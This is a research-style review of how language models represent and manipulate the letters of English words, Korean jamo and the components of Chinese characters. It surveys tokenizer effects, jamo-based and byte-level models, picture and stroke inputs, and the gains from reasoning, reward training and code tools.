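*CHARBENCH* tests only English, but Chinese tokenizers also merge characters into longer tokens. If long tokens have the same effect in Chinese, 师 should be harder to locate when it shares a token with 老 than when it has its own token. That would be a reason to give each character its own token, even though the token wouldn't show the character's radicals.

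### How models learn the spelling of tokens

A model can learn quite a lot about the letters in its tokens, even though its input doesn't show them. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models on English and trained a classifier to judge whether a token contains a certain letter from the token's internal values alone. The classifier was right 66.7% of the time for their main model and 84.0% for GPT-J, a larger published model, compared with 50% for guessing.

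They then removed possible sources of this knowledge one at a time. In one test, they replaced every letter in the training text at random, which destroyed all spelling and meaning. The classifier still reached 58.2%, but it fell to 50.0% when the tokens were whole words. The extra information must therefore come from the way byte-pair encoding cuts words. For example, the tokenizer may split *abcd* into *a* and *bcd* if it merges *b* and *c* first, or into *ab* and *cd* if it merges *c* and *d* first. The letters inside tokens therefore affect which tokens tend to follow one another, and the model learns these patterns.

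English spelling rules help even more. The letters *ck*, for example, rarely begin a word. With a tokenizer that cut words into groups of three letters, the classifier scored 50.1% on groups at the start of a word and 80.3% on later groups, where the preceding letters narrow down what can follow. Meaning and grammar had smaller effects. Removing endings such as *-ed* and *-s* from the training text lowered accuracy by 3 points.

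Sato and Sasano tested only English, and most of these clues would be missing in Chinese. When a character has its own token, ordinary text doesn't show which components are next to each other inside it. The character's meaning can still hint at its radical, which fits the finding that models name a character's first component far more accurately than its second.

Korean grammar may give a model a clue about spelling that Chinese doesn't. The particle that marks a topic is 은 after a consonant and 는 after a vowel, so a model can learn from ordinary sentences which syllable blocks end in a consonant. This might explain GPT-4's mistakes when it looked for ㄴ in a Korean greeting, since all four blocks it named end in a consonant. The idea would be easy to test on a larger set of blocks.

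Having information about a word's letters is also different from being able to use it. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that Llama 3 8B correctly spelled out 94.4% of English tokens with at least five letters. But classifiers trained on the values that models look up for each token could reliably identify only the first letter, and only in three of the four models. Models reconstruct most of the letters after the first at later layers. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy jumped shortly before the halfway point.

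Models spell words well but edit them badly. This may be because they can produce the letters one after another but don't have them all available at once for inserting or swapping. The letters they have already written may also help them spell, since the next letter of *language* is easy to guess after *l a n g u a*.

### Which failures the tokenizer causes

Tokens directly cause some failures. GPT-4o would be much less likely to give 骆 and 骶 the same radical if the two characters did not share a fragment. Tokens that hold only part of a character also cause invalid characters in a model's output. Qwen3-32B tends to skip 一个 when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. This error also comes from tokenization, since a different sampling method removed it without changing the model.

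Tokenization makes it harder for a model to list the parts of a character, but it doesn't determine how well the model does. Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B share a tokenizer, yet Edman and colleagues found that the 7B model listed the components of 1.4% of Chinese characters and the jamo of 24.7% of Korean blocks, while the 32B model scored 16.4% and 57.4%. The tokenizer can't explain this improvement, and it can't easily explain why both models did much better in Korean, since a whole-block token hides jamo as thoroughly as a whole-character token hides components. Hangul's simpler structure is a more likely reason.

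For English letter edits, long tokens and habit both seem to matter, and the cipher experiment can't show how much each contributes. Word edits in Chinese are hard mainly because the writing system doesn't put spaces between words, so the tokenizer isn't the main cause. Tokens are also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's difficulty with idioms written with homophones of their usual characters, since it could give the pronunciation of almost every one.

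An experiment like *TokSuite* is still missing for character parts. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a token for every character and one that splits characters into bytes, and ask both to list the components of Chinese characters and the jamo in Korean syllables. The byte model would probably be better at identifying radicals, but there is little reason to expect it to be better at identifying the 免 in 晚, which the bytes don't encode.

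## Giving models the parts or the picture of a character

Researchers have tried several ways to give models the information about characters that is missing from tokens. Some add the letters of each Korean block or a code for the parts of each Chinese character, while others change how the tokenizer splits bytes or replace text with pictures of it. Most of these studies test the models on ordinary language tasks such as translation, and few test whether a model can break a character into its parts.

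### Korean models that receive jamo

In 2017, Stratos built what was probably the first neural network to process Korean from its jamo. Unicode's formula splits each block into three letters, with an empty letter if there is no final consonant. The network looks up a vector (a list of learned numbers) for each letter and combines the three:

block = tanh(U × initial + V × vowel + W × final + b)

U, V and W are grids of learned numbers, b is a learned constant, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Each position in a block has its own grid, so ㄱ has a different effect at the top than at the bottom. Further layers combine the blocks into words.

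Stratos tested the network on parsing, or working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. It scored 91.5% with jamo, while a network that received whole words scored 82.8%. More than half of the different words in one test set had never appeared in training, but all the jamo had.

Most of this gain came from splitting words into blocks, not from splitting blocks into jamo. The same network scored 91.0% when it received whole blocks. On another test set, with twice as many sentences, it scored 77.3% with either blocks or jamo.

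*KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) applies jamo to BERT, a type of model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a text. The model receives three jamo per block and adjusts their vectors to the context. It adds the vectors of the initial consonant and the vowel, places the final consonant's vector beneath the sum, as in a written block, and merges the two into one vector. The main layers then process these block vectors. During training, the model must restore all three jamo of a hidden block.

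The researchers trained KOMBO and several versions of BERT on the same 6.2 gigabytes of Korean text. In the inference test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating this test with many letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard.

| Model and input | Reading comprehension | Paraphrase | Inference | Inference with typos |
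|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, jamo | 55.7% | 59.1% | 64.7% | 61.4% |
| BERT, blocks | 55.7% | 68.7% | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| BERT, ordinary tokens | 70.5% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, tokens that respect word parts | 66.2% | 68.1% | 73.8% | 62.1% |
| KOMBO, jamo | 77.5% | 70.9% | 73.8% | 68.1% |

BERT did worse at inference with jamo alone than with blocks, so merging the letters back into blocks seems to matter. KOMBO's inference score fell to 66.0% when the researchers split the letters further into lines and dots. They suspect that these inputs became so long that the model lost the end of the text.

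Kim and colleagues report an average gain of 2.11% for KOMBO over the version of BERT whose tokens follow the boundaries between word parts. Nearly all of the gain comes from reading comprehension and paraphrase. The two models score about the same on inference, and KOMBO is slightly worse at judging film reviews. KOMBO's advantage is clearer when letters are substituted, probably because a typing error changes one jamo and leaves the other two intact. But when letters are swapped, KOMBO is no better than BERT at the highest error rate.

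### How SCRIPT adds jamo to an existing model

KOMBO has to learn Korean from scratch, and its design doesn't write text. *SCRIPT* (2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a module that attaches to a finished model, including one that writes. Suppose the model has a single token for 갔다 ("went"). The module works as follows:

1. The model's own tokenizer produces the token for 갔다. A second tokenizer splits the same text into ㄱ, ㅏ, ㅆ, ㄷ, ㅏ and an empty final.
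2. A small network goes through the jamo in order and adjusts each vector to those before it.
3. The module adds the vectors of ㄱ and ㅏ.
4. It places the vector of ㅆ beneath the sum and merges the two into one vector for 갔. It builds a vector for 다 in the same way.
5. Another small network goes through the blocks in order. Its output at the last block, 다, becomes the jamo-based vector for the whole token.
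6. An attention layer, which weights vectors by their relevance, mixes the jamo-based vectors into the model's original vector for 갔다.

The main layers then run as usual. Developers train the module while fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so they don't need to repeat the model's original training.

The argument for using jamo is based on Korean grammar. The researchers compared blocks with their dictionary forms in a collection of three million words and found that 92.75% of the blocks that had changed had changed only in part, as when 하다 ("do") becomes 했다 ("did").

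They tested the module on four models with 110 million to 2.4 billion parameters. It raised the models' average scores across nine comprehension tasks by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The gains were often larger on writing tasks. On a task where the model builds a sentence from given words, EXAONE 3.5 2.4B's BLEU score rose from 28.4 to 31.8, and the much smaller KoGPT2's rose from 10.3 to 15.6.

The gain seems to depend on jamo. On five of the comprehension tasks, KoGPT2 averaged 72.2% without the module and 73.9% with it. The average fell to 69.3% when the module received whole blocks instead of jamo, and to 67.9% when it received the model's own tokens. Extra parameters alone therefore didn't help. But the module was designed for jamo, so these versions had little chance of doing well.

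None of these tasks requires a model to list the letters in a block. Grammar correction comes closest, because the correction often changes only one jamo. KoGPT2 with the module corrected 테니그 to 테니스 ("tennis"), while KoGPT2 alone left the error. On essays by learners of Korean, a 1.2-billion-parameter model's correction score rose from 38.9 to 41.7 with the module. But a model that knows the word for tennis can make this kind of correction without identifying the wrong letter.

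The module also raised the average similarity between the vectors of verbs and their past tenses from 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This similarity is useful for grammar, but it doesn't show that a model could name the ㅆ that distinguishes 잤다 ("slept") from 자다 ("sleep").

Both designs make training slower:

| Length of input | BERT | BERT with SCRIPT | KOMBO |
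|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 20 seconds | 58 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 87 seconds | 169 seconds | 308 seconds |

KOMBO is slowest on long texts because its main layers process every block separately, while an ordinary token often covers several blocks. SCRIPT keeps the original number of tokens in the main layers, but it works only with models whose internals people can access, and the model still writes its answers in ordinary tokens. Nobody has reported results for SCRIPT on models above 2.4 billion parameters.

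### Codes for Chinese characters

Work on the parts of Chinese characters started earlier. Stratos cites studies from 2014 and 2016 that used radicals to improve vectors for Chinese words. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (Xiang and Guan, 2026) cites two later models, Glyce (2019), which used pictures of characters, and ChineseBERT (2021), which used pictures and pinyin. In these designs, the ordinary token remains the main input and the new information supplements it.

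A code could also replace the character entirely, but each kind of code has a drawback. Pinyin gives 章 and 樟 the same spelling, *zhāng*. A list of components can't distinguish 杏 from 呆 unless it also records the layout. A stroke code makes the text much longer, since 晚 alone takes eleven strokes. A component code would make listing a character's parts almost trivial, since the input would already contain them. But developers would need a table of components for every character, and a model trained on ordinary tokens would need further training to use the code.

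As the mixed results of the picture-based *CNM-BERT* suggest, adding one kind of information about a character's form doesn't automatically provide the others.

### Bits, two-byte codes and models without a tokenizer

Other researchers have changed how computers divide up a character's numeric code. In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon and colleagues start from the fact that many Chinese and Korean characters share the first six of their 24 bits in UTF-8. They divide the bits into groups of six, nine and nine instead of three bytes of eight. Suppose a vocabulary has no tokens for 茎 ("stem") and 茅 ("thatch grass"):

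| Division | 茎 | 茅 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 11101000 10001100 10001110 | 11101000 10001100 10000101 |
| Groups of 6, 9 and 9 bits | 111010 001000110 010001110 | 111010 001000110 010000101 |

Both characters begin with 111010, so the tokenizer writes that group only once, and the pair takes five tokens instead of six. In a long run of such characters, the number of tokens falls by almost a third.

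The reduction in length was much smaller in real text. In the English–Chinese translation data, the part written in bytes became 6.4% shorter and the whole text 3.1% shorter. The Japanese–Korean data became 2.2% shorter. This is probably because characters without their own token seldom appear next to each other, and one on its own still takes three tokens.

In translation from Japanese to Korean, the method reduced the number of invalid outputs from 1,522 to 121 out of 5,000. Translation quality rose from 19.0 to 24.6 on BLEU but hardly changed on chrF. The model was no faster, taking 41.6 seconds for the test instead of 41.1.

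Moon and colleagues also tried to add the new tokens to an existing model, Llama 2 7B, by fine-tuning it, but the model produced nothing meaningful after 20,000 training steps, and they ran out of computing budget.

*BBPE16* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses UTF-16, another standard encoding, which stores most characters in use today in two bytes. The block 한 takes three bytes in UTF-8 (ED 95 9C) but two in UTF-16 (5C D5). The tokenizer then merges frequent pairs of bytes as usual. It converts text from UTF-8 to UTF-16 and back, so other software needs no changes, but a model has to be trained on the new tokens.

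They tested it only on speech recognition. With a tokenizer for English, Korean and Chinese, the number of tokens fell by 4.6% in Chinese and 1.2% in Korean. On a second Chinese collection it fell by 10.4%. Recognition errors stayed about the same.

Korean and Chinese share 573 tokens in Kim and colleagues' vocabulary, up from 95 with UTF-8, which they consider an advantage. But the shared tokens come from coincidences in how characters are numbered. Haslett found that such coincidences can lead models to treat unrelated characters as similar, and a speech recognition test wouldn't reveal that problem.

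A model can also do without a tokenizer and process single bytes. This should help with English spelling, because each letter is one byte and the model receives *cold* as four separate units. Chinese bytes don't work like that:

- 晚 is E6 99 9A
- its left part, 日, is E6 97 A5
- its right part, 免, is E5 85 8D.

晚 shares one byte with its left part, 日, and none with its right part, 免, so a byte model has to learn the parts of 晚 from other text, just as a token model does. In Korean, a byte model has to learn either the formula Unicode uses to compute a syllable block's code from its letters, or the letters of each block individually.

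The published gains of byte models on character tasks are hard to interpret. For example, *Bolmo*'s improvement on *EXECUTE* may come from training on character exercises rather than from processing text as bytes.

Bytes also require more computation. In *TokSuite*, Chinese text took about four times as many units in bytes as with Qwen 3's tokenizer. An ordinary attention layer compares every unit with every other, so it would make about seventeen times as many comparisons. Developers can avoid much of this extra computation by merging the units before the main layers, as KOMBO does with jamo.

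### Training a model on pictures of characters

Neither tokens nor bytes show a character's shape, so one remedy is to give the model a picture. Xiang and Guan tested this by training two versions of a small Chinese language model on news articles. One received the usual number for each character, and the other received a small greyscale picture of it, which an image network turned into a vector. Both predicted the next character by choosing from the same list.

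The pictures helped only at the start of training:

| Input | Accuracy after 8,200 training examples | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Character numbers | 5.8% | 39.1% |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 12.3% | 39.2% |

Xiang and Guan attribute the early lead to similarities between the vectors. Characters with the same radical look alike, so their vectors are already similar (0.27 on average) when the model has seen little text. The vectors for character numbers start out random, with a similarity close to zero. But predicting the next character depends mostly on which characters often occur together, and both versions learn that from the text.

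The final accuracy hardly depended on how much of a character the picture showed. With only the top half of each 8 × 8 picture, the model still reached 38.6%. Sixty-four grey pixels are enough to tell most characters apart, but too few to show every stroke clearly in a character with many strokes. The model may therefore have used the pictures mainly as another kind of identification number.

The study includes one test of look-alike characters, with only eight unfinished sentences. In one about a border soldier (战士), the picture model correctly preferred 士 to 土 ("earth") as the next character, and the other model didn't. However, the models usually gave both candidates a probability below 1%. According to the text, the picture model got six sentences right and the other model got three, but the detailed list shows seven and two.

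The picture model also scored higher on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge exam, with 26.2% against 22.3%. Random guessing among the four options gives 25%, so neither score shows knowledge of the answers, although Xiang and Guan treat the difference as a real advantage.

The simplest picture version needed only 7% more computation than the ordinary one, and it had fewer parameters because it didn't have to store a separate vector for every character. The comparison used randomly initialised character vectors, and the researchers expect a smaller early lead over a model that already has trained ones. They didn't test either version on naming components or counting strokes, so the equal final accuracy doesn't show that the two would do equally well on those tasks.

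### Images of false characters

Large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, don't necessarily use a picture well, even though they have seen far more pictures than this small model. In Wu, Stratos and Xu's tests, Claude 3 and GPT-4 named fewer components correctly from an image than from text.

Invented characters are a stricter test because a model can't identify them from memory. Li and colleagues found that models tend to read a false handwritten character as the nearest real one without flagging the error. Some models looked for errors as instructed, but they also marked many correct characters as false. They couldn't reliably distinguish a wrong structure from untidy handwriting.

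The same benchmark covers emoji, mathematical graphs, physics diagrams and chemical formulas. People did best at recognising symbols and got worse as the tasks required more reasoning. Models often showed the opposite pattern, especially in mathematics, where they could misread a graph and still reach the right answer from general knowledge. They could not compensate this way with handwritten Chinese, and did poorly at every level, from finding false characters to correcting a sentence.

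Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models learn to process images. A rough description of a photograph is usually good enough, so a model can learn to describe photographs without noticing small details, but one missing stroke can turn a Chinese character into a different one. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by training a model differently.

### Tracing strokes

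In *Enabling Stroke-Level Structural Analysis of Hieroglyphic Scripts without Language-Specific Priors*, Luo, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attend to strokes. Their system, HieroSA, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small Alibaba model that accepts images. HieroSA receives a black-and-white picture of a character and must output straight lines, each given by the coordinates of its endpoints.

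The training needs no table of strokes or components. A program checks points along each line and rejects the line if any of them falls on white. It then estimates how much of the black area the line covers, allowing for the thickness of the stroke, and rejects lines that add too little. The model learns by trying to raise this score:

score = share of the black area covered × (1 − penalty × number of rejected lines)

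A small bonus rewards answers in the right format. On Chinese characters, the results were:

| Model | Black area covered | Lines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| HieroSA | 78.5% | 6.1% |

The gap overstates how poorly the other models recognise strokes. A line that follows a stroke perfectly but starts slightly too far to the left gets no credit, so the test measures the precision of coordinates as well as recognition. HieroSA was also trained on the same score that the table reports.

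Luo and colleagues therefore added a comparison with a public dataset that records the strokes of each character. HieroSA placed its lines far closer to the real strokes than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 did. But the number of lines it drew was still off from the true stroke count by 5.5 on average, perhaps because it breaks curved strokes into several lines. In Wu and colleagues' tests, which used other characters, Claude 3's estimates from text alone were off by only 1.3 strokes. HieroSA traces a character's shape well but doesn't divide it well into the strokes a Chinese writer would count.

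Training on modern Chinese also helped with other scripts. The same model covered 60.9% of the black area in Japanese characters and 50.5% in oracle bone script, the earliest known form of Chinese writing, which has no standard list of strokes. The model doesn't group its lines into components, so it can't by itself identify 日 and 免 as the parts of 晚.

### Pictures written as text

In *TASE*'s dot-grid task, models named only 1.8% of the Chinese characters and 0.1% of the Korean blocks. The models received each 16 × 16 grid as text, so the task did not test the part of a multimodal model that processes images.

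A simplified grid for 口 shows the difficulty. On a page, it forms a square:

11111
10001
10001
10001
11111

A language model receives the square as the sequence 11111, 10001, 10001, 10001, 11111, with line breaks between the rows. The square's left side is made up of the first digit of each row, and these digits are far apart in the sequence. In a 16 × 16 grid, fifteen other digits and a line break separate two cells that touch vertically. Many tokenizers also merge several digits into one token, so the model doesn't receive each cell separately.

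People did well on this task because they could look at the grid. They would do much worse if somebody read the 256 digits aloud, which is closer to what the model receives. The task therefore tests whether a model can rebuild a two-dimensional shape from a sequence. A model that fails it could still recognise the same character in a photograph.

The models' much higher score on digits, 27.7%, is also less impressive than it looks. A random guess among the ten digits is right 10% of the time, while one among thousands of Chinese characters or Korean blocks is almost never right.

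## What reasoning, training and tools repair

A model that writes out intermediate steps can partly get around its tokenizer. Once it has spelled a Korean block as separate letters, those letters are part of the text it works from, and it no longer has to recall them from inside a token. Suppose someone asks how many times ㄹ occurs in 서울 사람들 ("people of Seoul"). To answer directly, a model has to recall the letters of five blocks and count them all at once. If it writes the letters down first, it can deal with one block at a time:

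| Block | Letters | ㄹ so far |
|---|---|---|
| 서 | ㅅ ㅓ | 0 |
| 울 | ㅇ ㅜ ㄹ | 1 |
| 사 | ㅅ ㅏ | 1 |
| 람 | ㄹ ㅏ ㅁ | 2 |
| 들 | ㄷ ㅡ ㄹ | 3 |

The model still has to fill in the middle column from memory. If it writes ㄴ ㅏ ㅁ for 람, it can count correctly and still answer two. The risk of a wrong split grows with the length of the text. The best open model in *EXECUTE* split 66.4% of Korean blocks correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would split all five of these blocks correctly about 13% of the time. Some wrong splits wouldn't change the count, because they don't add or remove a ㄹ.

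### When the first split is wrong

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from splitting and rebuilding blocks. In one of *NOLLI*'s Korean puzzles, Jamo Composition, a model splits blocks into letters, moves each initial consonant a fixed number of places along the list of 19, and puts the blocks back together. A move of one place turns 둘 into 뚤, because ㄸ comes after ㄷ. They gave 12 models different parts of this task, using 150 of the puzzles:

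| What the model has to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Move letters that are already separate | 97.9% |
| Split the blocks, then move the letters | 26.7% |
| Move separate letters, then build the blocks | 28.2% |
| The whole task | 21.9% |

The models could follow the procedure almost perfectly, but they couldn't reliably split Korean syllable blocks into letters or build blocks from letters. The whole task was only slightly harder than either half. The models solved more than the 8% or so of full puzzles we would expect if splitting and building failed independently, so a model that can do one can probably do the other.

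Another *NOLLI* puzzle complicates this explanation. A model has to find which digit each letter stands for to make a sum correct, and the Korean version uses jamo as the letters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 56.0% of these puzzles in Korean and 52.7% in English, although it solved only 5.7% of the Korean ciphers. Choi and colleagues explain that the sums treat jamo as arbitrary symbols. But in their example, the model has to find the value of 얼굴 ("face"), which requires splitting two blocks into jamo. Perhaps models are much better at splitting the blocks of familiar words than the strange blocks that a cipher produces.

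### Step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

In *TASE*, Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same questions with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". The last two columns show the gains in points from this instruction on tasks that treat words or characters as wholes and on tasks about their internal form.

| Model | Without | With | Gain, whole items | Gain, internal form |
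|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 24.6% | 37.3% | +14.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8% | 18.5% | +7.3 | +4.1 |
| Doubao Pro | 19.9% | 22.9% | +4.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.7% | 13.7% | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Doubao Lite | 16.3% | 16.4% | +0.1 | +0.2 |

In one example, GPT-3.5 answered directly and counted six *p*s in *rope-a-dope polyposis all-optical*. With the instruction, it counted two, two and one in the three words, and gave the correct total of five.

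Zhao and colleagues suggest that prompting can't create abilities that a weaker model lacks, which would explain why Doubao Lite gained almost nothing. But GPT-3.5 initially scored lower than Doubao Lite and gained much more, so a model's overall score doesn't predict how much prompting will help it.

o1-mini's gain, the largest, is also odd because OpenAI had already trained the model to reason before answering. The instruction may have made it reason for longer or helped it format its answers. *TASE* gives no credit for answers without the required marking, and Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 found the right word but put it in a sentence. With the instruction, it gave the word alone. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from better formatting.

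Models trained to reason do much better on *TASE*. OpenAI's o3 averaged 65.6%, while GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, averaged 27.4%. These two models may differ in many other ways. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a better comparison because they were built from the same base model. R1, the reasoning model, averaged 50.2%, and V3 averaged 33.7%.

R1's advantage over V3 was largest on tasks with whole items, where R1 averaged 50.2% and V3 28.4%. On internal form, R1 averaged 50.2% and V3 38.9%. In counting how often a word or character occurs in a text, R1 was correct 94.6% of the time and V3 63.1%, but in counting letters, components or jamo, R1 was only slightly ahead, at 75.0% to 71.3%. V3's answers averaged 729 characters, so it probably wrote out some steps too.

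Reasoning also helps with damaged Korean text. Lee and Lee found that it improved answers to questions with typing errors, although it improved answers to undamaged questions as well.

### Training with rewards

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 14B on new questions from the program that generated *TASE*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. Their method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

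They tried two kinds of reward. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, while the other gave partial credit. For counting tasks, the partial reward was:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + (correct count − model's count)²)

If the correct count is 3, an answer of 3 earns a reward of 1, 2 or 4 earns 0.5, and 1 or 5 earns 0.2. Partial credit is useful because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0, and the model can't learn which was closest.

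| Qwen2.5 14B | Whole items | Internal form | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| All-or-nothing rewards | 17.4% | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| Partial-credit rewards | 25.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

With partial credit, the score for whole items rose almost twice as much as the score for internal form. The largest gain was on counting how often an item occurs in a text, from 23.9% to 49.9%. The score for counting all the items in a text and writing texts of a set length rose from 4.9% to 27.2%. Scores on some tasks didn't improve. The trained model's score on restoring disguised text fell from 4.0% to 3.6%, although Zhao and colleagues print an example in which it restores a disguised Chinese sentence that it couldn't restore before training.

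The model gained most in English, where its score rose from 14.6% to 32.9%, compared with 8.8% to 16.0% in Korean and 13.9% to 18.3% in Chinese. Because the training and test questions came from the same program, these gains may not carry over to other tasks.

Training lengthened the model's average answer from 403 characters to 2,072. In one example, the model had to reorder the ten characters 除此之外的其他城市其 so that no character stayed next to one of its original neighbours. The trained model rightly began by listing the characters one by one, but it left out 除, so its final answer had only nine. Zhao and colleagues present this as an improvement, but the answer breaks the rule that every character must remain. The model's score on the reordering task was 0.2% both before and after training.

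### More reasoning on practical tasks

Hou and colleagues based *SubTokenTest* on work that people might give a model, because counting letters may seem too artificial to matter. They presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Its ten tasks include hiding private numbers in a text, lining up the columns of a table, and finding five stones in a row on a game board drawn with symbols. The tasks use English text, numbers and symbols, so the scores don't measure how well models handle Chinese or Korean.

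Nine models answered 1,700 questions. The table compares DeepSeek's two models and two reasoning settings of OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Hide private numbers | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| Find diagonal rows of five | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| Restore disguised letters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% |
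| Line up a table | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% |

The comparison within o4-mini is the clearest evidence that more reasoning helps, because only the reasoning setting changes. Raising it made little difference to rebuilding text from keystrokes but more than doubled the score on diagonal rows.

More reasoning also uses more tokens. R1 used about 2,100 per keystroke question, compared with 21 for V3. In one case, R1 used over 12,000 tokens trying to split a single row of a game board into its symbols.

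Training to reason didn't always help small models. On two sets of questions about maps, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 11% and 18%, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29% and 33%. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model scored 69% and 80%, compared with 37% and 47% for Qwen. The comparison at 7 billion parameters is inexact because DeepSeek built that model from a mathematics version of Qwen.

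Hou and colleagues also varied how long the small reasoning model reasoned about questions on biological sequences such as DNA. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and if it went on too long, they cut it off. Its answers improved up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then got worse. This was one small model on one task, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished isn't the same as letting it reason until it stops on its own.

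Finally, they tested whether the internal values of Qwen 2.5 7B contain information about letters. They gave the model 39,831 English words and trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict how often each letter occurs in a word, using only the values at the word's last token. The predictions improved sharply within the first two or three layers. They were best for ordinary words, worse for words with disguised letters, and worst for random strings. The model therefore has a good deal of information about letters before it writes anything, especially for familiar words, but the experiment doesn't show whether it uses that information when it answers.

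### The newest Chinese and Korean results

In the most recent comparison for Chinese, from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B with and without reasoning on their 15 Chinese character tasks. Reasoning raised its average from 54.4% to 87.8%. On the English *CUTE* tasks, reasoning raised it from 75.2% to 89.4%.

Reasoning must have repaired much of the model's difficulty with counting, locating and reversing characters. Without reasoning, it scored between 6% and 23% on these four tasks. With reasoning, it scored 87.8% across all 15 tasks, so it must have averaged at least 54% on these four, even if it answered every question in the other 11 correctly. But the reasoning can be long. Deleting a word from an English sentence took an average of 3,306 tokens with reasoning on, and 36 of 100 attempts reached the length limit.

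Zhang and colleagues also retrained the model to read and write single bytes, which lets them compare a changed tokenizer with reasoning:

| Chinese character tasks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 87.8% |
| Byte version | 64.0% | 89.1% |

Reasoning helped far more than bytes did, and with reasoning on, the two versions were almost equal. The byte version was better at editing but had lost some of the original's knowledge. Without reasoning, it scored 57.5% on choosing a character with the same sound, compared with 96.5% for the original, and 47.0% on stroke counts, compared with 63.0%. Reasoning didn't restore this knowledge, which is consistent with the idea that written steps help a model use what it knows but can't supply facts it never learned or has lost.

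Zhang and colleagues excluded *EXECUTE*'s three component tasks from their results because the public files contain no instructions for them, so the study does not show whether reasoning helps a current model list the parts of 晚.

The newest Korean scores are from *NOLLI*, which Choi and colleagues published in August 2026. On the full Jamo Composition task, the models ranged from nearly 90% to zero:

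| Model | Reasoning | Jamo Composition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | off | 46.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 8.7% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | on | 0.0% |

Reasoning alone is clearly not enough, since even LG's EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model, solved nothing with reasoning on. Qwen3.5 397B did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning off, though a model in that mode can still write out steps in its answer. Choi and colleagues didn't run the same model with reasoning on and off, so we can't tell from these scores how much reasoning helps in Korean. Neither their study nor Zhang and colleagues' includes the strongest models of late 2026.

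### Programs and lookup tables

A model that can run code doesn't need to remember the letters in a Korean block. This short Python program counts ㄹ in 서울 사람들 with Unicode's numbering formula:

```
count = 0
for block in "서울사람들":
    n = ord(block) - 44032
    count += (n // 588 == 5) + (n % 28 == 8)
print(count)
```

The number 5 is the position of ㄹ in the list of initial consonants, and 8 is its position in the list of finals. The program prints 3. It would miss the ㄹ in 닭 ("chicken"), whose final is the cluster ㄺ, so the programmer has to decide whether clusters count. Unicode's standard method for breaking up blocks produces one code point for an initial ㄹ and another for a final ㄹ, and both differ from the code point for ㄹ typed by itself. A program that breaks up blocks this way and then searches for the typed letter finds nothing.

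For Chinese, a program has to look up the answer. Unihan, Unicode's free character database, lists characters' radicals and stroke counts, and Zhang and colleagues used it to mark their test. But to find both parts of 晚, the program needs a separate table of components.

Zhao and colleagues made the *TASE* answer keys in the same way, with a software library that splits Korean syllable blocks and a dictionary of Chinese components. A model with access to both could answer many of the questions about parts by copying the characters into a program. Copying is easy for current models. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B copy a list of 12,126 Chinese characters twice, it made three mistakes in 24,252 characters.

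A score on these tasks therefore means little unless one knows whether the model could use tools. The test measures what a model remembers and how well it can work with it, but if the model has tools, the test mostly measures whether it recognises that it should write a program and writes a correct one. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe giving their models tools, and no results have turned up for a late-2026 model using code or a lookup table on jamo or Chinese components. The low scores from 2024 and 2025 are no reason to assume that such a model would fail.
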